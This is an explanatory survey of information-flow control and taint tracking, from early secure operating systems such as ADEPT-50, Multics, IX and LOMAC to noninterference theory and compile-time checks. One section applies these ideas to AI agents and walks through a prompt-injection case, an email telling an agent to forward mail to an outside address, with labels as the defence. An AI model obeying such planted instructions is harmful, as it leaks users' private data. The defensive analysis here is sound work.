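# Information-flow control and taint tracking, from secure operating systems to AI agents, and their cost in usefulness

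## What does tracking information flow add to ordinary permissions?

Information-flow control (IFC) enforces rules on where data, and anything derived from it, may go inside a computer system. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when a program copies the data or computes with it, and blocks any action that would send the result to someone the label does not allow. Labels can also record how trustworthy the data's sources are, so the system can keep untrusted input from influencing important decisions. Secure operating systems have used IFC since the 1960s, and since 2024 researchers have applied it to AI agents, which often read text from strangers while holding private data. In both settings it has made systems less useful, because labels spread and the system ends up refusing harmless work.

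Under ordinary permissions, the operating system records who may read and who may write to each file. Suppose an accountant may read the payroll file and may write to a public folder where the company keeps its lunch menus. She runs a reporting program, which acts with her rights. The program opens the payroll file, then creates a new file in the public folder containing everyone's salary. Both permission checks pass. Nobody misconfigured anything, since the accountant needs both rights to do her job. The system allows the leak because it checks each access separately and doesn't track whether data read from one file is written to another.

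It has long been well known that ordinary permissions on a file don't carry over to copies of it. Sandhu illustrates this in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't let Harry read it. Dick copies the file, and because he owns the copy, he can let Harry read it. This can happen without Dick's knowledge, since Harry could have given him a text editor containing a Trojan horse that secretly makes the copy while Dick works. A 2026 security course at POSTECH, a Korean university, still teaches the same point, using a salary spreadsheet and malware running under an HR employee's account.

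To give read access only to programs that will not leak, an owner would have to know what each program does with the data after reading it, and permission checks don't provide that information, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. Encryption doesn't help either, because it protects data on the way to the receiver but gives no assurance about what the receiver does after decrypting it. IFC separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, a distinction Denning (1976) draws in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model leaves out, for example, who may execute a given piece of code, and she concluded that a practical system needs ordinary permissions as well as flow control.

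### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the general difficulty. A customer runs a service, which is a program somebody else wrote, on confidential data. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves the wrong output as evidence, or by passing the data to the program's owner, which generally leaves no sign. Confining the service means preventing it from transmitting information to anyone except its caller.

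Lampson's list of possible leaks runs from the obvious to the obscure. The service can write to a file in its owner's directory, or send a message to a process that the owner controls. It can put the data in a temporary file, which the owner reads before the service deletes it. It can encode data in the bill, since the owner receives a copy; a strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but doesn't eliminate it. It can also signal through file locks. If the operating system refuses to open a file for reading and writing at the same time, a service with only read access can open and close a file in a pattern, and a second program can detect the pattern by trying to open the same file. The service can also vary its load on the machine, and another program running there can detect the slowdown. Lampson used the term covert channels for paths of this last kind, which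 nobody intended for communication.

Barring a program from calling any other program would certainly confine it, but Lampson rejected this rule as quite impractical because even input and output involve calls to the operating system. He instead let a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and required any other program it calls to be confined too. The restriction therefore follows the computation from program to program, which is close to the idea of a label that follows data.

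Denning saw that tracking information flow could let a system block less. At the time, the usual way to stop services from leaking confidential data was to prevent them from keeping any information, confidential or not, after they had finished with a customer. A system that tracks which information came from confidential inputs can let the service keep the rest. IFC is therefore more restrictive than ordinary permissions but less restrictive than isolation, so whether adopting it adds or removes restrictions depends on which of the two a system used before.

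### Labels and joins

A label is a mark on data, a running process or an agent's working text, recording who may read it and how far its sources are trusted. Taint is a label that marks data as secret or untrusted and passes to whatever a program derives from that data. Deciding what label to put on a result computed from several inputs requires some mathematics.

Denning's model has three parts: a finite set of labels, a relation that defines which labels' data may flow to which other labels, and an operation, the join, that gives the label of combined data. She argued that consistency alone requires these parts to form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound. The join gives this bound, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each input's label.

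Both halves of the definition matter. If the sum of *a* and *b* could carry a weaker label than *a*, a program could remove *a*'s restrictions by adding zero to it. A label stricter than necessary would add no protection. If *a* and *b* may each flow separately into some file, a program could move them there one at a time and combine them on arrival, even if the combined flow were forbidden.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, gives an example of a join, the operation that combines the labels of two pieces of data. Each label is the set of people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

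{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join. A more restrictive label has fewer readers, so joining labels means intersecting their sets of readers. If someone then adds a paragraph from a third document, which only A and D may read, the intersection is empty and nobody may read the combined text, even though every step was harmless.

For trust, the simplest lattice has two labels, and the join needs no calculation:

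trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

If a system keeps a single label for a trusted report, pasting in one sentence from a stranger's email makes the whole report untrusted. A finer scheme labels data with everyone who might have contributed to it. The join of two labels is then their union, so combining data from {A, B, C} with data from {B, C, D} gives {A, B, C, D} as the possible writers. Systems that track both secrecy and trust can give each piece of data a label for each and join the two kinds separately.

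Confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality stops an employee from learning the boss's salary, and integrity stops the employee from changing his own. Sandhu also showed that inverting one of the lattices makes the standard rules for confidentiality and integrity the same.

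The integrity half of information-flow control goes back to Biba, whose ideas appear in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. The report deals with indirect sabotage, in which a critical program relies on data or code that an attacker has modified. One example is a database of interstate transport routes that many harmless programs read and that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. The database needs a trust label separate from its secrecy label, because almost no one should be able to change it even though almost everyone may read it.

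One policy in the report, the low-water mark (a counterpart of the high-water mark that secrecy systems already used), lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. From then on, the program may not modify anything above that level. The report describes, early and very clearly, how such labels can make a system less useful. A program could inadvertently disrupt its own processing by reading something that removed its right to modify objects it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it.

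Integrity doesn't exactly mirror confidentiality, because, as Sabelfeld and Myers point out, a system can damage integrity without any outside influence by computing the wrong answer. Labels can establish that no untrusted data went into the payroll total, but not that the total is right.

### Explicit and implicit flows

So far the examples have involved copying data or computing with it. Denning called these explicit flows, and distinguished them from implicit flows, in which information passes through the choice of what to do. Consider a program with access to the boss's salary and to a public variable:

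```
public := 0
if salary > 200000 then public := 1
```

The program writes only the constants 0 and 1, which are not secret, and never copies the salary. But anyone who reads the public variable afterwards learns whether the salary is above or below 200,000.

A system that checks labels while the program runs can catch part of this by detecting that the second assignment depends on a secret condition. But if the salary is 150,000, the second assignment never happens, so the system has nothing to check, even though the 0 left in the variable is as informative as a 1 would have been. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that to catch this case, the system would have to work out what the program might have modified on paths it did not take, which is not feasible at run time. The system can instead treat everything after the branch as secret, but then labels can only rise.

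Taint tracking attaches labels to data at run time, joins them at each operation, and checks the resulting label before data leaves. In practice it usually covers only explicit flows. Information-flow control (IFC) is the wider field, which also includes the rules that labels are used to enforce and methods that examine a program before it runs. For example, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning proposed a compile-time check with the confinement problem in mind.

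Costa and colleagues state that taint tracking in their agent system guarantees explicit secrecy. If the system applies the same sequence of operations to two situations that differ only in their secret data, the public data comes out the same. This guarantee does not cover the system's choice of sequence, from which an observer may learn something. The researchers accept this gap deliberately. Under the stronger property of noninterference, changing the secrets never changes anything an outsider can see. In their setting, enforcing it would amount to banning any tool that might write somewhere public after any tool that might have read a secret.

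Even with explicit flows alone, a system that could only raise labels would be of little use to a payroll department. The company has to publish its total wage bill, which is derived from every confidential salary in the file. A person or program with the authority to do so must therefore deliberately lower the total's secrecy label, a step called declassification. The equivalent for trust is endorsement, as when a clerk checks the bank details in a supplier's email against the signed contract and marks them as fit to use. Both are hard to express in the lattice. If secret data may flow to a sanitizing program, and the program's output may flow to the public, then the ordering implies that secret data may flow directly to the public, which the rule was meant to prevent. Sandhu notes that designers typically handle such cases as exceptions outside the lattice. The system's guarantee then depends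 on how well those exceptions were judged.

### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, which reads text and generates more. At each step, the program gives the model its context: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run an external function, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, with arguments the model chooses. The program runs the function, adds the result to the context, and repeats the process until the model gives a final answer. Tool results often contain text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user.

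Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. Ordinary permissions allow this, as they did for the payroll program, because the agent may both read and send her mail. Lampson's customer had to worry about the author of the service, but here the hostile instructions arrive in the data, even if the program was written in good faith. Trust labels therefore matter as much as secrecy labels.

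With labels, the malicious email enters the context as untrusted, and the join makes the whole context untrusted. A policy can then forbid the agent to send anything from an untrusted context. This block holds however persuasive the email is, because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the user's own request also involves sending a message after reading strangers' emails, so in a simple agent the same policy blocks that too.

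### What counts as usefulness

Usefulness here mainly means how much legitimate work remains possible. For agents, the usual measure is the task completion rate, the share of benchmark tasks that an agent finishes. From the start, Lampson promised that a confined program could not leak, but explicitly did not promise that every program that works unconfined would still work under confinement. Speed also matters. Lampson wrote that closing covert channels might require slowing a program down or generating spurious disk accesses.

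Usefulness also depends on how rarely a person must step in. A system can ask the user to approve blocked work, but Costa and colleagues warn that such prompts can lead to confirmation fatigue, and that attackers can use social engineering on the person who approves. An agent that asked permission before every tool call might finish all its tasks and still be barely worth having, so a completion rate means little without the number of interruptions. Ordinary permissions also set a high standard for ease of use. Mao, Li and colleagues (2008) observed in *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control* that operating systems mostly rely on permissions that owners set at their own discretion, which are more user-friendly than mandatory controls but leave the system open to Trojan horses and buggy programs.

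## How did early secure operating systems track classified data?

Governments labelled documents long before computers existed. In the American system, a document carries a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and sometimes one or more compartments, which restrict it to people working in a particular area. A reader needs a clearance at least as high as the level, and access to every compartment. When computers ran one job at a time, operators could protect such documents by locking the machine room. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. Because these users could have different clearances and the machine could hold files with different classifications, the operating system had to prevent users from reading files they weren't cleared to see.

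### ADEPT-50 and the high-water mark

*Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes one of the first operating systems to compute labels automatically. The System Development Corporation built ADEPT-50 for an IBM 360 computer, partly with money from the Pentagon's research agency. The Department of Defense had not yet approved the system for classified work when Weissman wrote the paper.

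Each file in ADEPT-50 had one of the four levels, a set of compartments (the system allowed 16, with names such as CRYPTO or SENSITIVE) and a list of permitted users. When someone logged in, the system started a job, which covered everything that person did in the session, and gave it a ceiling. The ceiling's level was the lower of the user's and the terminal's, and its compartments were those that the user and the terminal had in common:

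level(job) = min(level(user), level(terminal))

compartments(job) = compartments(user) ∩ compartments(terminal)

In Weissman's example, a user cleared for Top Secret uses a Secret terminal that shares none of his compartments. His job can open Secret files, except those in a compartment.

The system also kept a running history of what each job had opened. Write A(e) for the highest level the job has met after opening its *e*-th file, and C(e) for the compartments it has met. The history starts at the lowest level with no compartments, and every file the job opens updates it:

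A(e) = max(A(e−1), level of the file)

C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ compartments of the file

Together these are a join, as Denning defined it seven years later. A new file took A(e) and C(e) as its label, and at first only its creator could open it. Weissman and his colleagues called the history the "high-water mark", after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been.

Suppose a user with a Top Secret clearance and access to CRYPTO and SENSITIVE logs in at a terminal cleared for Secret and CRYPTO. The job's ceiling is Secret with CRYPTO, and the session goes like this:

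| What the user does | High-water mark afterwards |
|---|---|
| Logs in | Unclassified, no compartments |
| Opens an Unclassified telephone list | Unclassified, no compartments |
| Opens a Secret report in the CRYPTO compartment | Secret, CRYPTO |
| Creates a memo about parking spaces | Secret, CRYPTO |

The memo contains nothing from the report, but the system labels it Secret and CRYPTO, so most of the people who need the parking information can't read it. The label depends on the order in which the user worked. If he had written and closed the memo before opening the report, it would have been Unclassified, because the system recalculated a new file's label when the job closed it.

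Weissman reported considerable controversy over automatic classification. Operations staff feared too many files would be overclassified, while security officers feared too many would be underclassified. He wrote that his scheme rarely underclassified files but tended to overclassify those that a job created late. He defended it as a heuristic, arguing that people make most new files from existing ones.

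ADEPT-50 printed the current mark on the terminal about every hundred lines, as a reminder to the user and as a classification stamp for the printout. A user could lower the job's ceiling during a session to avoid opening something highly classified by accident, but he couldn't lower it below the mark. The owner of a file could change "any of the access control information of the file". If that included the classification, as the wording suggests, the user could relabel his memo by hand, and ADEPT-50 relied on him to do it honestly.

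The high-water mark affected only new files, and an existing file kept its label whatever the job had read. This makes sense for reading, since a Secret job that looks up a word in an Unclassified dictionary shouldn't make the dictionary Secret, but it is unsafe for writing. ADEPT-50 used the same test for both, comparing the file's label with the job's ceiling and ignoring the mark. A job that had read the Secret report could therefore copy it into the dictionary, which would still be labeled Unclassified. So Weissman's claim about underclassification is fair for new files, but a Trojan horse could write to an existing one. In its 1977 report on integrity, MITRE called the earlier high-water mark policy inherently vulnerable to this kind of attack. MITRE's own version didn't let a process modify anything below its level.

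The security features took little labour or machine time. Weissman estimated that they accounted for about five percent of the effort of building the system and ten percent of its 50,000 instructions. In normal operation they used one or two percent of processor time. The largest overhead was a check on input and output requests, which took 5 to 10 milliseconds per call. This overlapped with the transfers themselves, so it slowed only programs that kept the processor busy. He suggested that the features might even have made the system faster overall, because the audit records had revealed many small ways to speed it up. He was less happy with the structure of the code. The team had hoped to isolate the security-critical part for inspection, but enough of it was scattered around the system to lower confidence in the whole. Labels that were too high were probably a bigger problem for users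 than the overhead, but he gave no figure for how many files ended up with them.

### Bell-LaPadula: two rules and fixed labels

During the 1970s the American military concluded that no existing computer system met its requirements for handling classified documents, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*. Research led by Roger Schell, an Air Force major, produced explicit models of what a system should enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best known of these models at MITRE between 1972 and 1975.

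Their model gives a level to every process and every file, where a level again means a classification plus a set of compartments. It has two main rules, usually called "no read up" and "no write down":

A process may read a file only if level(file) ≤ level(process).

A process may write a file only if level(process) ≤ level(file).

A Secret process can read a Confidential file but can't write to it. It can write to a Top Secret file but can't read it. The rule against writing to a lower level blocks the copy into the dictionary, whether or not the program is malicious. MITRE summarizes the model as allowing information to move only upward, even when untrusted processes move it.

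ADEPT-50 would have let the user write the parking memo, but would have given it too high a label. Under Bell-LaPadula, a process running at Secret can't write an Unclassified memo, so the user has to write it in an Unclassified session, where he can't read the Secret report. This is more predictable, because the outcome no longer depends on the order in which he opens files. But he must choose a level before he starts work, and change sessions if he chose wrong.

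Bell and LaPadula kept labels fixed partly because they were required to. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, Bell (2005) recalled that they had been directed to exclude dynamic changes of classification. The assumption that something's level does not change while the system is using it later became known as the tranquility principle.

Researchers later disagreed about how firmly the model contains that principle. McLean (1987) described a hypothetical System Z, which responds to any access request by lowering every label in the system to the lowest level and then granting the request. Each state it reaches obeys both rules, since a process and a file at the same level may always interact. System Z therefore meets the model's definition of security, even though it lets anyone access any file. McLean concluded that a definition of security has to cover how a system moves between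 states as well as the states themselves.

Some of the model's defenders answered that it implicitly forbids changing labels, which rules out System Z. McLean replied that the published model contains no such ban, and that one of its rules for Multics would violate it. *The Bell - La Padula Model* (1985), an exposition for a British workshop on formal methods, supports his second point. It lists Multics rules for changing a process's current level and for changing a file's level. McLean also objected that a model with no exceptions would be too restrictive to use, so real systems would have to break it somewhere. The usual exception was the trusted process, which may write to lower levels because someone has examined it and decided that it won't leak data.

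### Labels in Multics

Multics was a large time-sharing system that already had elaborate permissions. Multicians' *Multics Data Security*, from a site kept by people who worked on the system, gives the example of a user named Jones who wants colleagues on the Budget project to be able to read and run one of his files. Jones decides for himself who gets access, and writes an access list that gives him full rights, lets anyone on Budget read and execute the file, and gives everyone else no access.

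The access isolation mechanism added mandatory labels, which owners can't override. Multics then checked both the list and the labels, and refused access if either check failed. If Jones's file is Secret, a member of the Budget project who is working at Confidential can't access it, even if Jones puts the whole project on the file's list. Owners still decided who could use their files, within the limits set by the labels.

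The mechanism came out of joint work by the Air Force and Honeywell, which by then manufactured Multics, on holding two levels of classified data in one system. According to Multicians, buyers of large Multics systems included the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon and other agencies concerned with security. Few other customers bought systems of this kind.

### IX and labels that float

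McIlroy and Reeds (1992), in *The IX Multilevel-Secure UNIX System*, presented a variant of AT&T Bell Laboratories' research Unix that, like ADEPT-50, computes labels as work proceeds. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, gives outputs a classification as high as that of the inputs they came from. Bellovin (2006), on a mailing list for developers of the NetBSD operating system, called IX the oldest implementation of such floating labels that he knew of. ADEPT-50's high-water mark is 23 years older, though only the job's history and the new files labeled from it had floating labels.

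IX tracked flows more closely than ADEPT-50. It kept labels on individual processes and files and updated them at system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to read or write data. A process that reads a Secret file becomes Secret. If it then writes to an Unclassified file, that file's label can rise too, which closes the hole in ADEPT-50 without blocking the write.

If the labels on both processes and files can float, classifications can spread through a whole machine. MITRE had considered a similar policy for integrity, in which labels sink instead of rising. It warned that ill-considered behaviour would leave every process and file at the lowest level of anything the process had read, and judged the policy ill-suited to a computer system. IX limited the spread by setting a ceiling on how high a label could float and by allowing labels to be frozen, so that the kernel refused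 any operation that would otherwise have changed them. If an administrator froze the label on the shared dictionary, for instance, a Secret process that tried to write to the dictionary would get an error.

The labels applied to everyone, including the superuser, the account that can override permissions on an ordinary Unix system. Someone still had to repair the machine and declassify documents, so McIlroy and Reeds designed what they called structured privilege, which let administrators make exceptions to the rules in a controlled way. This privilege could be divided, so that a project could receive authority over its own region of the label space and manage its own security there, with no power over anyone else's. Later systems took this idea of local authority over labels much further.

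IX also came with a program for running several sessions in separate windows of one terminal, each with its own classification. Someone could read the Secret report in one window and write the parking memo in another, and the memo would stay Unclassified because the process that wrote it was not the one that had read the report. Bell-LaPadula also requires two sessions for this, but the windows made switching between them much easier. A private channel protected exchanges such as typing a password, so that another program couldn't eavesdrop on them or imitate the login prompt. In *Multilevel security in the UNIX tradition*, McIlroy and Reeds traced their approach to the original Unix, which was small and easy to understand and got its power from generality rather than from many features.

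### Biba's rules for integrity

The systems described so far protect secrets. Biba's integrity levels can have the same names as secrecy levels, but they measure how much harm a malicious change to the data would do. The route database in MITRE's report, for example, could be Unclassified for secrecy and Top Secret for integrity.

Biba's strict policy reverses the two Bell-LaPadula rules. A process may read only data at its own integrity level or higher, and may write only at its own level or lower. The levels are fixed, so a trusted process can never read an untrusted file, even just to display it. Researchers at Stony Brook University, who built a later system in this tradition, consider the low-water mark policy strictly more usable because it lets all safe operations finish.

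Write I(p) for the integrity level of a process and I(f) for that of a file. Under the low-water mark policy, reading the file changes the process's level to

I(p) after reading = min(I(p), I(f))

and the process may write to a file only if I(f) ≤ I(p). A third rule stops a process from invoking another one above its own level, because otherwise it could have the more trusted process do the damage.

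MITRE's report proves that these rules cover chains of any length. Suppose one process reads file 1 and writes file 2, a second process reads file 2 and writes file 3, and so on. After reading file 1, the first process is no more trusted than that file. It can write only to files no more trusted than itself, so file 2 is no more trusted than file 1. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the last file can't be more trusted than the first, and data from an untrusted download can't reach a trusted system file, however many processes pass it along.

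The report calls the policy's behaviour in practice "rather disagreeable" because a process can lose access to files it needs, and says this makes general-purpose programming awkward at best. A programmer writing a library routine can't know which files its callers will still be able to write to when they call it.

MITRE also considered allowing the write and lowering the file's label instead of refusing the write. An untrusted process could then overwrite the route database, and the lower label would reveal the damage but not prevent it. That is of limited help to someone who needs the routes in an emergency.

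### LOMAC

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) introduced a wide audience of Unix developers to a low-water mark system for Linux, designed for people with no interest in security models. Over the previous 25 years, projects had demonstrated useful mandatory controls on Unix, but mainstream systems had not adopted them. Fraser suspected that typical users didn't think the protection was worth the incompatible software, extra administration and disrupted habits. LOMAC therefore had to run on standard kernels, work with existing programs, need no local configuration and go unnoticed by most users.

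LOMAC has only two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, while users' own files, downloads and everything that arrives over the network are low. LOMAC uses a list of 25 rules to set a file's level from its location, and that level never changes. A process normally starts at the level of the process that created it, and falls to low when it reads anything low. A low process can't modify high files or send signals to high processes, and it can never return to high.

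This puts most processes at the right integrity level without anyone assigning them. When an ordinary user logs in, the shell reads the user's settings, which are low-integrity, so the shell and everything it starts become low-integrity too. A web server becomes low-integrity when it receives its first message from the network, which is also the first moment an attacker could have taken it over. LOMAC can't detect whether the server has been compromised, so it treats every process that has read untrusted data as if it might have been.

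Fraser drew the line between high and low files roughly where Unix already separates files owned by root (the superuser) from files owned by ordinary users. Marking more files high would have given more protection but broken more programs. With the line there, LOMAC mostly refuses things that Unix would have refused anyway. But if a low process gets root's privileges, which would give it control of an ordinary Unix machine, LOMAC still prevents it from modifying the system files.

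Some programs have to do what LOMAC forbids. One standard Linux program receives network settings from a remote server and writes them into a protected configuration file. The logging program collects messages from low processes and stores them in a high log. The secure remote login program has to read from the network and then start a high session for an administrator. Fraser put these on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demotes. He also wrote a trusted copying tool that lets an administrator promote a downloaded update after checking it. If an attacker takes over one of these programs while it's running high, LOMAC won't stop the attack, so the list has to stay short, and a person has to choose what goes on it.

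### Losing rights in the middle of a job

The hardest compatibility problem came from demotion. In a message to developers of a secure version of FreeBSD, Fraser (2000) described a failure that he had seen many times in early prototypes and that involved no attack or mistake. He would run a program that lists the running processes and send its output through a pipe, a temporary connection between two programs, to a second program that displays it a page at a time. Both programs and the pipe started high. The first program became low when it read some low system information, and LOMAC then blocked it from writing to the pipe, so the second program displayed nothing.

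The same thing happens with files. LOMAC compares levels at each read and write, so permission to open a file doesn't guarantee permission to use it later. A high program might open a configuration file for writing, read a low file to decide what to put in it, and then be unable to write to the configuration file. The Stony Brook researchers call this self-revocation, because the process has lost its rights through its own action, and they point out that applications aren't written to handle it. Most programmers check whether a file has opened and then assume they can write to it.

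Fraser handled pipes by treating all the processes in one Unix job as a single subject. When the first program reads low-integrity data, LOMAC demotes both programs together and stops checking the pipe between them. To keep this safe, it lets only processes in the same job use the pipe. The listing appears, but the display program also becomes low-integrity, even if it never needed the untrusted part of the data. This worked for commands typed at a shell but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs, which use pipes differently. Fraser was already experimenting with a version that gave pipes their own levels.

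Grouping doesn't restore a process's right to write to a high file after it has read untrusted data, because the policy forbids untrusted data from reaching that file. A system can refuse the read instead, as Biba's strict policy always does. A later Linux module demoted processes where it could, and denied the read where it couldn't safely revoke rights that a process already held. The Stony Brook system tries to avoid self-revocation by tracking actual information flows instead of relying on process groups.

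LOMAC treated everything in the shared temporary directory as low, so high processes couldn't use it effectively. Programs that depend on temporary files, including the standard C compiler and the Emacs editor, wouldn't run at the high level. Fraser considered two solutions, but both had drawbacks. Giving each level its own temporary directory might confuse users who couldn't see each other's files. Letting files take their creator's level would complicate the code, which used a file's location to determine its level.

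### What LOMAC cost

Fraser measured speed by running the same work with and without LOMAC. Building a Linux kernel took 278 seconds instead of 270, a slowdown of 3.1 percent. A web server's speed changed by no more than the random variation between runs. Tests that exercised the kernel directly slowed down more, by 9.5 percent for copying files in small pieces, 11 percent for sending data through pipes and 16.4 percent for starting programs. He attributed the last slowdown to the search through the list of location rules, which he had not yet optimized, so that figure is a poor measure of how much label tracking itself slows the system.

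Fraser's evidence on LOMAC's usefulness was an anecdote. The laboratory's chief scientist had been running LOMAC on his workstation but switched it off in January 2001 because of a bug. Fraser fixed the bug, reinstalled LOMAC one evening and forgot to tell anyone. The scientist worked on the machine for eleven days without noticing, until Fraser mentioned it. Fraser acknowledged that the scientist had used the machine only lightly in that time, and that nobody had done a formal usability study.

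LOMAC could stay invisible to users partly because it restricted so little. A malicious download can't alter the system's programs, but it can destroy the user's own documents, which are at the same low level as the download. An earlier version protected some of these files with a third level, between the system and the outside world, but users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels and pick the right one each time. Fraser left the third level out of the later version. The 2001 version also had gaps in its tracking. A process could bypass it by mapping a file into memory and changing it there, without the system calls that LOMAC monitored, and LOMAC had too few controls on several other ways for processes to share data.

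## Can a system catch every leak without blocking harmless work?

The early systems made mistakes in both directions. ADEPT-50 overclassified harmless memos and let secrets into Unclassified files. Better engineering can fix the second fault, but theory limits how far any system can reduce both at once. Stating those limits requires a definition of a leak that doesn't depend on a particular mechanism.

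### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced a definition of security called noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. Earlier definitions, such as Bell-LaPadula, listed the reads and writes a system should permit. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), Rushby objects that such a list gives no guidance where the mechanism it describes falls short, and that a system can follow the list and still be obviously insecure, as McLean's System Z was.

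Rushby treats a computer as a machine that performs one action at a time and returns an output for each. Every action belongs to a domain, such as the Secret users, and a policy states which domains may influence which others. For a sequence of actions α and a domain v, purge(α, v) is the same sequence without the actions of any domain that may not influence v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every next action a,

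output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here run(α) is the state the machine reaches by performing α from its starting state, and dom(a) is the domain that performs a. In words, users get the same outputs as they would if everyone who isn't allowed to influence them had done nothing.

Suppose a Secret process opens an Unclassified dictionary for reading, and an Unclassified process then tries to open it for writing. If the operating system doesn't allow both at once, the Unclassified process's attempt fails. It would have succeeded without the Secret process's action, so the system violates noninterference. Yet both processes obeyed Bell-LaPadula, since the Secret process was reading down and the Unclassified process was writing at its own level. This is the file-lock signal from Lampson's list of leaks.

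Nobody can test the equation on every possible sequence. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which Rushby proves in his own notation, replaces it with conditions on single steps. They must hold for every domain v:

- If two states look the same to v, any action by v returns the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to v, performing the same action in both leads to states that still look the same to v.
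- An action by a domain that may not influence v leaves the state looking the same to v.

The proof compares a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged one. Both runs start in the same state. Actions that occur in both runs can't make them look different to v, and neither can the actions that purge deleted, so v's next action returns the same output in both.

For a single program, researchers use a similar definition. Write m₁ =ᴸ m₂ when two memories agree on every public variable, and c(m) for the memory that program c leaves behind when it starts from m. Noninterference requires that

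if m₁ =ᴸ m₂, then c(m₁) =ᴸ c(m₂)

A program that publishes a company's total wage bill fails this test, because the total changes when a secret salary does. Noninterference in this form therefore rules out all declassification. Rushby uses an extended definition, due to Haigh and Young, for policies that let Top Secret data reach Confidential users only through a trusted downgrader. Under this definition, a Top Secret action may affect what a Confidential user sees only if the downgrader acts in between. This controls the route the information takes, but somebody still has to specify what the downgrader may release.

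### Checking a program before it runs

Denning and Denning turned the lattice model into a check that a compiler can make. The programmer declares a fixed label for each variable, and the compiler applies two main rules:

An assignment y := f(x₁, …, xₙ) passes if label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ) ≤ label(y).

A conditional "if e then S" passes if label(e) ≤ label(v) for every variable v that S might change.

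Loops follow the same rule as conditionals. A sequence of statements needs no check of its own, because if data may flow from a to b and from b to c, the lattice already allows it to flow from a to c.

The program that revealed whether the boss earned more than 200,000 fails the second rule because its condition is secret and the variable it sets is public. The compiler rejects it whatever the salary is. Checking in advance also doesn't slow programs down when they run.

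The check can still miss a flow that the program text doesn't show. In one of Denning and Denning's examples, a loop repeatedly adds a secret number to a running total and writes the number of additions to a public file, until the total exceeds the largest number the computer can store and the program stops. If the secret is a salary of 200,000 and the limit is 2,147,483,647, the last count in the file is 10,737. Dividing the limit by that count gives 200,008, close to the actual salary. Their solution was to switch off such interruptions unless the programmer declares how to handle them, so that the compiler can check the handling too.

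### Why no checker can be exact

Ideally, a checker would reject a program only if some run of it really sends information to the wrong place. Suppose P is any program that doesn't use the two variables below:

```
run P
public := secret
```

The second line leaks the secret if P halts and never executes if P runs forever. A checker that was always right would therefore determine whether P halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. Denning and Denning make the same argument with an assignment that happens only if some function halts.

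A checker that always gives an answer must therefore pass some leaky programs or reject some safe ones. Denning and Denning chose to reject any program whose text contains a forbidden flow, whether or not the program can ever execute it. If z is secret and y is public, their compiler rejects this:

```
if x = 0 then
    if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment can never run, so the program is safe. Few people would write such a program, but the same caution also blocks ordinary code. A library sorting routine must accept data with any label, so the programmer has to declare its input at the highest level. The output depends on the input and needs the same label, so a caller who sorts an Unclassified telephone list gets back one labeled Top Secret.

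The library could include a separate version of each routine for every combination of input labels, but four levels and two inputs already require 16 versions. Denning and Denning preferred to single out routines that compute their results only from their inputs and public constants, and write to nothing else that outlasts the call. A sorting routine that keeps no log is one example. For these routines, the compiler can give each result the join of the labels in that call.

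Fixed labels cause another kind of false alarm, which Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, illustrate with two lines:

```
secret := 0
if secret then public := 1
```

The first line overwrites the secret, so the second reveals nothing about it, but a compiler that gives each variable a fixed label still rejects the program. A flow-sensitive analysis, which lets a variable's label change as the program proceeds, lowers the label after the first line and accepts the program.

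### A leak through an assignment that never happens

Changing labels while a program runs creates a new difficulty. Take a monitor that updates a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it. The new label is the join of the labels of the data assigned and of any condition the assignment depends on. In this program, *h* is secret and the constants are public:

```
t := true;  out := true
if h then t := false
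if t then out := false
```

| Statement | If h is true | If h is false |
|---|---|---|
| t := true; out := true | both true, both public | both true, both public |
| if h then t := false | t becomes false and secret | skipped; t stays true and public |
| if t then out := false | skipped; out stays true and public | out becomes false and public |

Whether *h* is true or false, *out* ends up equal to *h*, and the monitor labels *out* public. When *h* is false, the program never executes the assignment that would have made *t* secret, so the monitor treats the second condition as public. When *h* is true, *t* is secret, but the program skips the assignment to *out*, so *out* keeps its public label.

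Denning traced a program of this form, which she credited to Fenton, and showed that it also defeats the high-water mark in ADEPT-50. One process runs the first conditional and another runs the second. Neither process's mark ever falls, but the second process starts with a new mark that doesn't reflect the condition the first process tested.

Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs of a program, but a monitor observes only one. To prevent leaks that depend on code that didn't run, a monitor must either block some harmless operations or use information about that code.

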